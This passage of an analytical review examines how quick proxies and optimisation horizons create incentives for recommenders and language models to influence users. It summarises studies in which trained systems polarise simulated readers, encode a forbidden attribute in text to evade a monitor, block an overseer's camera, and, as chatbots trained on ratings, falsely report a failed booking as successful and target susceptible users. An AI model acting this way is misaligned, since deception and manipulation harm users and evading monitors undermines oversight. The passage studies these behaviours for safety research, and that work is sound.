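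Later work applies a similar idea to systems that people can train. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that the agent then has an incentive to control its current situation and current reward, including the overseer's approval, but not any later situation or reward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the general rule that such myopic training should make no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. It also warns that a naive version might produce agents that can't plan far ahead.

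A platform's delay is a much weaker version of this rule because it expires. The service eventually records the day-60 outcome, since its goal is retention. Krueger and colleagues say that hiding incentives, for example through offline training, is common but potentially brittle, because people who don't realise that their training method hides an incentive may change the method and reveal it. Replacing a slow outcome with a proxy is a change of this kind.

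### Learning before the outcome arrives

*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) shows how much faster a system can learn with a proxy. Its motivating example is an ebook shop that wants to recommend books customers will finish within 90 days. The proxy is how far each buyer has read after one day.

Their "factored forecaster" consists of two models. One estimates $h(z \mid x)$, the probability that book $x$ leads to proxy value $z$, and it updates as soon as the proxy arrives. The other estimates $g(y \mid z)$, the probability of outcome $y$ given the proxy, and it updates only when outcomes arrive. The forecast combines them:

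$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} g(y \mid z)\, h(z \mid x)$$

The slow model doesn't depend on the book, so it can use what the shop learned from older books. Leaving out the book is exactly right only if, once the proxy is known, knowing which book it is wouldn't help predict the outcome. This is the surrogacy assumption with a book in place of a treatment.

Mann and colleagues measure performance by regret, the forecaster's total loss in excess of that of the best possible predictor. Let $D$ be the delay, $N$ the number of items and $T$ the number of predictions. They count the delay in predictions rather than days, because a popular new item may require millions of predictions in a week. A forecaster that ignores the proxy and learns about outcomes directly has a regret of at least

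$$\Omega\!\left((D+1)\,N \ln \frac{T}{N(D+1)}\right).$$

For the factored forecaster, with $|Z|$ possible proxy values and $|Y|$ possible outcomes, the regret is at most

$$O\!\left((D+1)\,|Y||Z| \ln \frac{T}{|Z|} + |Z|\,N \ln \frac{T}{N}\right).$$

The delay multiplies the number of items in the direct forecaster's bound, but the two are added in the factored forecaster's bound. The direct forecaster may have to make $D$ predictions about each new book before it gets any feedback on that book. The factored forecaster has to wait only while it learns how the proxy relates to the outcome, which it can then apply to every book. With 1,000 books, a delay of 10,000 predictions, three proxy values and two outcomes, the leading terms are 10 million for the direct method and 63,000 for the factored one, ignoring logarithms and constants.

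This comparison is for the worst possible order of items, such as a burst of predictions about each new book. If items come at random from a fixed distribution, the direct forecaster's regret also grows as $D+N$. The proxy is therefore most useful to a platform that keeps adding new items.

Mann and colleagues tested the method on about 8,300 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. The task was to predict whether a project would get at least three saved changes in the next three weeks, and the proxy was whether it got none, one or more in the first week. Partway through, they switched from quiet projects to busy ones. The factored forecaster recovered roughly two and a half weeks sooner than the direct one, but its predictions remained somewhat inaccurate because the relationship between the proxy and the outcome had also changed. A version with a "residual", an extra term that corrects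 the forecast for particular items once outcomes arrive, did better.

They found a similar pattern in an online marketplace, where the proxy was available after two days and the outcome after seven. When new items appeared every day, both factored versions did better than the direct forecaster. When the mix of items changed slowly, the direct forecaster did better than the plain factored version, whose assumption didn't hold, and about as well as the version with the residual. In simulations where the proxy was pure noise, the plain version usually did worse than a forecaster that ignored the proxy. The advantage therefore depends on having a good proxy or a way to correct a bad one.

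In none of these experiments can the forecaster influence anyone. But if a recommender used the forecasts, the same speed would help reinforce influence on the proxy, because the fast model learns how each item changes early behaviour, whatever the reason for the change. Suppose the video service introduces a kind of serial that raises users from two active days in their first week to five but leaves their chance of staying at 40%. Within about a week, the fast model learns that people who watch these serials are active on five days. The slow model, fitted to older titles, gives such users a 70% chance of staying. A recommender that ranks titles by these forecasts will promote the serials until day-60 results correct the error, about 53 days later. If it finds a new kind of title with this effect every week, it will be promoting seven or eight of them at any time.

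That correction comes only if the team still uses the slow outcome. In their work on podcasts, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between replacing the slow outcome with a proxy and using the proxy alongside it, either to fill in missing outcomes or to model both jointly. A system that replaces the outcome keeps promoting the serials indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues treat their early signals as imperfect indicators, so later results can still change the estimate.

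### How the optimization horizon changes the incentive

A proxy brings feedback forward, but it can also shorten the optimization horizon. A recommender rewarded for first-week activity gets no reward for what happens in week two. Some researchers have recommended short horizons to avoid influence incentives, while others have pointed out that a short horizon can create them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a short horizon can have either effect.

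They model a person whose way of evaluating an AI system's actions can change over time. The system influences the person if those evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. The length of the horizon matters in three ways.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to change someone's tastes, a system that trains over five steps can't learn to do it. Farquhar and colleagues found a comparable effect in a simple grid world, where an agent could block a camera with one box and then collect reward for pushing both boxes into a hole. The agent learned to do this when they trained it over a long horizon but not when they trained it one step at a time.

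A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, because the system has more time to recover its initial loss. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He dislikes it at first, so the system loses 100 points, but afterwards he gives each such recommendation 100 points. The influence becomes worthwhile from the third step. Their theorem generalises this to cases where a person can have two sets of preferences and, once changed, cannot change back. If the system could earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could otherwise, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the evaluations the person gives at each moment will make the change.

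But a longer horizon can also expose the later drawbacks of influence. People click on clickbait at first, then lose trust in the recommendations. Suppose clickbait gets three clicks on the first day and one on each later day, while honest recommendations get two a day. Clickbait is ahead after one day, the totals are equal after two, and honest recommendations are ahead from the third day on. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

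Quick proxies therefore remove some incentives and add others, even when the team converts an autosurrogate into a long-run estimate. Sigerson and colleagues note that this conversion can be as simple as multiplying the short-run effect by a conversion factor. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which version scores highest, so clickbait that wins on first-week activity will also win on the converted estimate.

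Since no horizon removes all the incentives, Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives that differ in which of a person's past, present or possible preferences count. Three of these discount or exclude changes that the system caused:

| Objective | How it treats influence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural shifts reward | Evaluates actions by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
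| Constrained real-time reward | Maximises current satisfaction, but only among policies that leave the development of preferences unchanged | In most of their examples, the only allowed policy is to do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Requires every set of preferences the person could come to have to rate the policy at least as well as doing nothing | May also allow nothing except inaction |

The natural shifts reward can still encourage a system to influence people, because their preferences can change once they get what they wanted. The paper's example is a man who longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. A system that acts on his original ambition will push him to become one, which changes his preferences and leaves him unhappy.

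All three objectives also require an estimate of what would have happened without the system. A video service would have to estimate how its users' tastes would have developed if it had never recommended anything, which an A/B test between two recommenders doesn't measure. Carroll and colleagues use simple constructed examples to show that each objective can fail, but these don't show how often it would fail on a real platform.

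### Accurate and inaccurate surrogate indices

A surrogate index serves the same purpose as a value estimate in reinforcement learning, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. This prediction lets a training algorithm evaluate an action without waiting for all of its consequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next situation. An index that predicts day-60 activity from a user's first week in effect estimates the value of having a user in the state that week describes.

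Combining the two theories gives an argument that neither makes on its own. If surrogacy and comparability hold for every action $a$ that a recommender could take, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S)\mid a\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid a\,],$$

and whatever maximises the index also maximises day-60 activity. A recommender that trains on this index gets the incentives of a 60-day horizon after only a week. It has no reason to use clickbait that drives people away, but it does have a reason to create habits that keep them watching for two months.

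Farquhar and colleagues came close to testing this. They had a language model rewrite loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the rewritten text without mentioning it. It didn't learn to do this with myopic training, in which a monitor judged only the text.

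Then they changed the score for the rewriting step to the result of a loan decision, which a frozen model made from the text. They still trained one step at a time, but the encoding came back, this time in how positive or negative the text sounded. The score now contained information about later consequences, so shortening the training horizon no longer kept those consequences from influencing training.

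Using a surrogate index breaks the same rule, though the parallel isn't exact because the index predicts consequences from data on past users instead of simulating them. Farquhar and colleagues say that the overseer's approval must not depend on observed consequences of the action, and a user's behaviour in the first week is an observed consequence. A product manager who judges a proposed change by reading it before launch would satisfy the rule.

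An inaccurate index creates a different incentive. In the earlier notifications example, an error of 3 points turned a loss into a predicted gain. A recommender trained on such an index gets as much reward for increasing the error as for increasing retention, and the error may be easier to increase.

An inaccurate index seems to encourage a system to exploit its errors, but an error matters only if the system's actions can change it. If an index overestimates everyone's chance of staying by five points, the comparison between two actions is still correct. An accurate index seems to encourage long-term influence, but it is no worse a target than retention itself. If people stay because the service is good, the index provides the quicker incentive to keep them that the team wanted. If they stay because of habits they regret, the problem comes from rewarding retention, and the index only makes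 it develop faster.

A team could also make its index less accurate on purpose to remove an incentive, a trade the counterfactual oracle also makes. For example, the index might leave out any activity that follows a notification, so that the recommender gains nothing by sending more notifications. But the team must know in advance which kinds of influence to exclude.

Making an index more accurate still leaves a recommender with an incentive to influence people, but shifts that incentive from exploiting the index's errors to changing the slow outcome itself. A recommender can also have both incentives, since its index may be accurate for the actions it takes today but wrong about ones it discovers next month.

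### Which influence delay still blocks

Whether a proxy removes the protection that delay provides depends on what the influence changes. For the video service, the table compares a recommender that gets feedback only from day-60 activity with one that gets it only from first-week activity.

| What the influence changes | Example | Feedback from day 60 only | Feedback from week one only | Does delay still protect users? |
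| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy only | Reminders that make people open the app briefly | No reward | Reward within a week | No |
| Slow outcome only | A habit that first appears in the second month | Reward after 60 days | No reward | Yes |
| Both in the same direction | Cliffhangers that create a daily habit | Reward after 60 days | Reward within a week | No |
| Both in opposite directions | Notifications that raise activity at first but drive people away | Penalty after 60 days | Reward within a week | No |

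The worry that a quick proxy removes a protective delay applies best to the cliffhangers, where the incentive already existed and the proxy makes it much easier to learn. With the reminders and notifications, users were protected by the choice of day-60 activity as the metric, rather than by its delay. That metric didn't reward pointless reminders and it penalized annoying notifications, so replacing it with the proxy creates a new incentive to send both.

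Delay still protects only against influence that leaves no early trace. That protection ends if the service later trains on its stored day-60 results. It also shrinks as the index becomes more accurate. For example, if analysts discover that watching at the same hour every evening predicts a lasting habit and add this to the index, the recommender can get credit in week one for creating the habit, as it already could for using cliffhangers.

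Influence can also lower first-week activity while raising day-60 activity, as when a service holds back its best serials to keep people waiting. The proxy would penalise this, so it would protect users better than the delay did. But it would also penalise genuine improvements whose benefits take time to appear.

### How much of a selected gain is real

Even if no system learns to exploit the index, choosing the version with the highest score favours versions with large errors. Suppose the true effects of new versions and the errors of the index are independent, both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and both have the same variance. Then for a version with index score $i$, the expected true effect is

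$$\mathbb{E}[\,\text{truth}\mid \text{index}=i\,] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{truth}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{truth}}^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}\; i = \frac{i}{2}.$$

Half of any gain that the team selects is therefore error. If the error variance is three times as large, three-quarters of the gain is error. This happens even though the index is right on average across all versions.

For example, suppose true effects and errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points of retention. Of 100 versions, the one with the highest index score will on average score about 0.35 points but have a true effect of only 0.18. A team that waited and chose by the true effect would gain 0.25 points.

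The proxy can still be worth using because it allows more rounds. Suppose the team compares two new versions in each round and gains accumulate. Six rounds a year with the true outcome would add about 0.34 points of retention. Fifty-two rounds with the index would add about 2.1 points, six times as much, but also 2.1 points of error. Some of that error may be harmless, but some may come from annoying notifications or other ways to raise activity without serving users. Selection on the true outcome wouldn't favour such versions unless they helped retention.

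This calculation assumes that errors are independent of true effects and that very large errors are rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop those assumptions. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error, and study what happens to $G$ as one selects for ever higher values of $M$.

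When $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the goal varies more than the error, they find that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,G\mid M>m\,] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

The goal keeps rising as the proxy rises, but among cases above a high threshold the correlation between the two falls towards zero. This has been called the benign form of Goodhart's law. For a platform, it would mean that the versions with the best scores are better on average, but that their scores are little help in identifying the best of them.

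The condition that the goal varies more than the error matters because the share can be negative without it. If the error has four times the variance of the goal and the two have a correlation of −0.75, the ordinary formula for normal variables gives a share of −1/4. A version that scores 4 points on the index would then lose 1 point of retention on average. Errors can cause this without being extreme if they are large and tend to be higher for harmful versions.

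Extreme errors can make matters worse. A heavy-tailed distribution produces very large values much more often than a normal one. Earlier work had shown that if errors are heavy-tailed, true effects are not, and the two are independent, pushing the proxy higher eventually stops raising the goal much. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the errors depend on the goal and the goal falls to its minimum. The goal has an exponential distribution, so it is never below zero, and large errors are likely only when the goal is small. If $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $k$ is a number that is larger for lighter tails, then

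$$\mathbb{E}[\,G\mid M>m\,] \sim \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{k-1}.$$

Doubling the threshold $m$ reduces the expected goal to a quarter for $k=3$ and to a sixteenth for $k=5$. So the expected goal falls faster when the errors are less heavy-tailed, which is the opposite of the independent case. In this construction, lighter tails mean that a very large error is likely only when the goal is even closer to zero.

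This is a constructed example, and the formula describes what happens as the threshold grows without limit. A team that chooses among 100 ordinary versions may never get near a threshold high enough for the formula to apply. A recommender that trains on the index could get closer because it searches far more possibilities. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Without such a study of its own index, a platform can't tell which result applies.

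Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to harm the goal. They conclude that optimisation of general-purpose AI systems must be limited, because a failure could mean an irreversible loss of control. Platforms face the same uncertainty, since data on past versions don't reveal the index's errors for new ones. But the case for a limit is weaker there, because a platform that still measures day-60 activity can discover that a version has reduced it and withdraw that version, although by then people will have been using it for two months.

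## Simulations and training experiments on influence incentives

Krueger and colleagues built the first experiments to test directly whether selection among versions of a learner can reveal an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden. They used problems so simple that a lack of capacity or practice was unlikely to stop a learner from exploiting the incentive. Each problem, which they call a unit test, offers an intended way to score well and an unintended way that works by changing the learner's future data. A learner fails the test if it changes the data.

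### Two tests with a hidden incentive

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step and tries to minimise its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But the prediction for the second number also affects what happens next:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{y}_2 > 0.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

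If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, $y_1$ will be zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected error on $y_2$ and reduces the next expected error on $y_1$ by $\sigma^2$, so it lowers the total expected error when $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the error at the current step, so it doesn't encourage the learner to accept a larger error now for a smaller one later.

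The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more at the current step, whatever it did before. But cooperating adds a full point to the next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Despite its name, cooperation is the behaviour the designers don't want. They set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it should maximise only its current reward, which it does by defecting. An agent that cooperates is giving up current reward to improve its future circumstances, as a recommender might do by changing its users.

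### What selection among learners revealed

With ordinary training, the learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained on its immediate loss or reward, and selection used the same measure, taken at the last of the $T$ steps. Yet many learners now predicted more than 0.5 in the supervised test and cooperated in the dilemma.

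Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. They were also more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and selection can then copy it. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that selection produced the unwanted behaviour only with short intervals and a fairly large population.

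The behaviour also appeared with an interval of one step, when each learner's score covered only a single reward, so selection looking further ahead than training can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation between a learner's present policy and its past one. Suppose every learner is cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 once, because it still benefits from its earlier cooperation, and gets copied. From the next step on, it earns −1/2 while those still cooperating earn 0, so selection then favours the cooperators.

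They ran two control experiments to distinguish between these explanations. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to increase the total reward over the last $T$ steps. This loop produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than one, as one would expect if the total had to include both the reward lost and the reward gained by cooperating.

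The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with a discount factor of zero. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, its estimates mostly compare the reward for continued defection with the reward for continued cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the experimenters chose a particular starting state and gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these, it always learned to defect.

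The Q-learning result is fragile, but it suggests how a system trained on a short horizon could still learn to act on an incentive to influence later outcomes. Suppose a video service rewards its recommender only for same-day watching, and a cliffhanger on Monday makes people watch more on Tuesday. If the recommender tends to show the same person cliffhangers on consecutive days, some of the extra watching caused by Monday's cliffhanger will be attributed to Tuesday's. The recommender could then learn to favor showing cliffhangers every day, even though each reward covers only one day.

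### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The user's type then becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much it likes the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

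A site like this can become easier to predict by losing most kinds of users or by narrowing the interests of those who remain. The experimenters compared learners that only trained with learners that were also selected for accuracy every ten steps. Both conditions used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and 20 trials with matching random seeds.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users change faster. Users' interests moved further from where they started, and the user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Since a recommender might change users more just because it is more accurate, Krueger and colleagues also compared the two conditions at equal accuracy. The selected recommenders caused more change than the ordinary ones above 60% accuracy and less below it. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit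 the incentive. If so, a test on a weak recommender could miss a problem that appears once the recommender improves.

Users changed in both conditions. The experiment shows that selection can increase such change when the change improves the score, even though nobody altered the metric. It doesn't show that recommenders narrow people's interests, because the simulation makes every recommender change its users. The result held as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of users and the mix could change faster than individual interests did.

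### How closely this resembles repeated A/B testing

Population-based training resembles how a platform team repeatedly chooses among versions using a short-term proxy. None of these experiments tested that comparison, so what follows is inference.

Both procedures run whole systems on the people they affect, measure the results, and keep the systems that score well. The interval in the simulation corresponds to the length of a test, which is shorter with a seven-day proxy than with a 60-day outcome. Shorter intervals revealed the incentive more often, but this does not necessarily count against quick proxies, because the benefit of influence in the unit tests arrives just one step later and even a short interval can include it. The REINFORCE control is a better guide to a single A/B test, since it showed no incentive when the interval ended before the benefit arrived. A seven-day test would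 likewise miss influence whose benefit first appears in the second month.

There are three important differences:

| | Population-based training | Repeated A/B tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What selection copies | All the parameters of the best learners, which replace the worst | Usually one chosen version or design change, which engineers may then retrain |
| Rounds of selection | One after every interval, which can be a single step | At most 52 a year with a seven-day test |
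| Users | Each learner keeps its own population and any changes it has caused | Versions draw users at random from one population |

Copying parameters makes selection more powerful because it preserves whatever a learner has picked up by accident, some of which will be lost if engineers retrain the winning design from scratch. Selection may also need fewer rounds than expected. The simulated user base collapsed within a few hundred steps, or a few dozen rounds of selection, but one can't convert these steps into weeks because the experimenters chose how much each step changes people.

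Drawing users from one population removes the effect that appeared with an interval of one. A new version and its rival start each test with similar users, so neither has an advantage from users it has already influenced, and each can gain only from its influence during the test. If users in different arms affect each other, for example by sharing videos, some of that gain will reach the rival, which weakens the incentive further.

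### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which gives the benefits of a learner's influence to other learners. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step, in a fixed rotation. With 100 learners and selection every ten steps, each learner visits ten different copies before selection takes place. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma loses the half point, and the next learner to arrive gets the extra point, so cooperating gives the first learner no advantage in selection.

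Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests almost to its level under ordinary training, and it stopped Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping learners between copies of the site didn't work in the news simulation. All the copies began with the same users, but they soon diverged, and the best recommendations for one copy were no longer the best for another. Swapping mostly made learning harder when there was no selection, and it had no noticeable effect on how much users changed when there was selection.

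A platform could try something similar by assigning each user to a different version every day. Each version would then have the difficulty of serving people whom other versions had changed, and the platform would lose information it wants. If a better recommender made people more likely to come back next week, the other versions would get the credit. Swapping hides good long-term effects as well as the gains from manipulation, so a company that wants to retain users has little reason to adopt it.

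### Recommenders that learn to change what people want

In the news simulation, influence on users was a side effect that selection amplified. Other experiments train a recommender directly on rewards that include the results of its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that offered a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. The simulation had five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others.

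The simulation assumes that showing people articles from the opposing side makes them more partisan, which simplifies a finding from research on social media. A user's probability of clicking on an article from their own side could rise as high as 75%.

The recommender used Q-learning, this time with credit for later clicks, and learned a strategy with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying whether the user was left-wing or right-wing. Then it mostly recommended articles from the opposite side, although these got few clicks. For the second half it recommended articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on. The recommender couldn't polarise centrists, so it recommended what they already liked. The same stages appeared with four kinds of user that it had not been trained on.

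Suppose seven right-wing articles were enough to raise the strongly left-wing user to the 75% limit. Showing them in place of left-wing articles would lose about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks, and the next 15 left-wing articles would gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks. If the session ended after ten articles, the three remaining left-wing articles would recover only about one click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had got the most clicks. It earned a similar reward without a strategy of polarising people, though it would sometimes have polarised them by chance. Yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy. A platform therefore can't assume that a recommender won't manipulate people just because doing so adds little to its score. However, the experiment used a simple form of Q-learning that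 provably converges on the best strategy, unlike the methods in commercial systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose it for that guarantee, and they acknowledge that their simulation reveals little about how the behaviour would appear on a real platform.

The simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* compares short and long horizons more directly. It represents a user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and engagement is higher the closer an item lies to that direction. Simulated users gradually shift toward tastes that they expect the recommended content to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

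The experimenters trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. They then judged each recommender's choices by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they had started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions whose objective included all three measures, to penalise changes in taste.

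| Engagement judged by | One-step | Long-horizon | One-step, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the same people, with their original tastes, would have placed no value on its choices. The one-step recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Penalising the long-horizon recommender reduced its engagement by 30% and kept people's tastes much closer to what they would have been without its influence.

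A real platform can't observe its users' true tastes, so the experimenters also tried estimating them with a model trained on past interactions. The estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but overrated the unpenalised one, putting its total on the three measures at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. The experimenters had also chosen a setup in which a recommender trained over a long horizon would act on the incentive to influence users, and they point out that not every real setting will be like this.

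### Language models trained on users' ratings

A chatbot can influence its own feedback within a single conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether language models learn to do this when trained on ratings from simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chatbot, a small model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

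In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the experimenters treated the top sixteenth by rating as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the model to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, then started the next round with the updated model. The ratings were a very quick proxy, since conversations had only one or two rated turns.

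They tried four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone describes a problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for carrying on | To encourage the habit |
| Someone asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | To claim success, or talk the person out of booking |
| Someone wonders whether to try something harmful | The person doing it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
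| Someone asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The experimenters got similar results with three sizes of Gemma-2, another family of models.

The booking conversations show most clearly what a quick proxy leaves out. The user wants a ticket but can't see that the booking tool has failed, and rates the conversation before finding out that there is no ticket. Falsely claiming that the booking succeeded therefore raises the rating without getting the user a ticket.

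### Whether the models single out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in these conversations into two groups, because it would be unrealistic for everyone with a gambling problem to reward a chatbot for encouraging their gambling. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest gave good ratings to sound advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as easily led or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent.

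Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Targeting the gameable users scores higher than treating everyone alike, because encouraging harmful behaviour in all users would lose ratings from the other 98%, and encouraging it in none would miss the high ratings available from the 2%.

To test whether the profiles made targeting too easy, the experimenters changed what the chatbot could see. In one version, the profiles differed only in the person's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to treat people who liked red differently from those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with descriptions of gullible people, perhaps because such descriptions make a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical information, and the chatbot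 could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. So the chatbot can target people without any notion of vulnerability, as long as it can see some sign that correlates with how they will rate it.

This kind of targeting would be hard to notice in the averages that platforms use for launch decisions. If a chatbot treats 2% of people badly and they rate it higher as a result, the overall rating and the behaviour most people see will both look fine. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, many of the trained models differed little or not at all from the original, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

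Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Even when conversations about safety made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful replies, although they improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before each update often helped. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag these replies as harmful.

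*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses similar therapy, advice and political conversations, and finds that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou study competition for simulated audiences rather than individual ratings, and report that gains in sales, votes and engagement came with more deception and disinformation.

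### Rating a reply after seeing its consequences

People may rate a false booking claim highly because they haven't yet seen its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) tests a remedy with chatbots that advise people on decisions. Before rating the advice, evaluators see a simulation of what would happen afterwards. In three advice tasks and in experiments with people, chatbots trained on these ratings served users' interests better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

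The method helps here because the feedback reflects the outcome, whereas a delay had kept it out and let bad advice earn good ratings. But the method relies on an evaluator who cares about the user's interests. If the simulated outcome were 60 more days of subscription, the same method would teach a chatbot to give whatever advice keeps people subscribed. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that depend on many later events.

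Of these experiments, *RLHS* comes closest to comparing a quick proxy with a slow outcome, but its outcomes are simulated and available immediately. None of the others trains the same system on both, so they don't measure how much protection a real delay would have given.

### How much a simulated user can establish

The designers of all these simulations built in a way to gain by influencing people. The simulations can show that a learning procedure will find this opportunity without instructions, and which changes to the procedure make this more likely, but they can't show how often real users provide such an opportunity or how much a real recommender could change them. Failing a unit test is more informative than passing one, since a learner that behaves well in a two-action game may still find a way to gain from influence in a richer environment.

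Williams and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that their simulated users are unrealistic. The chatbot learned to target 2% of users, so the result requires only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones. But those users' ratings must still reach the training loop. The simulated users rated every reply, whereas most real users don't. If one conversation in a hundred gets a rating and 2% of users are gameable, a million conversations yield about 200 ratings from gameable users. A model could learn from these, but the signal would be much weaker than in the experiment.

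Simulated users may also reward things that real ones wouldn't. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent to complete tasks for a language model that played the user. When the simulated user was set to respond almost the same way every time, the agent earned high rewards in training but became less robust because it had adapted to that user. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* found that a measure of harm only partly explained the ratings from gameable users. In conversations where people wanted encouragement, replies that asked questions scored higher and replies that hedged scored lower. For political questions, a structured format raised the score. Some of what a chatbot learns from simulated users may therefore be style.

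The experiments also provide little evidence about slow manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective. That has not been tested, so their evidence is about influence that earns a reward almost immediately.

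### Training on real users' reactions

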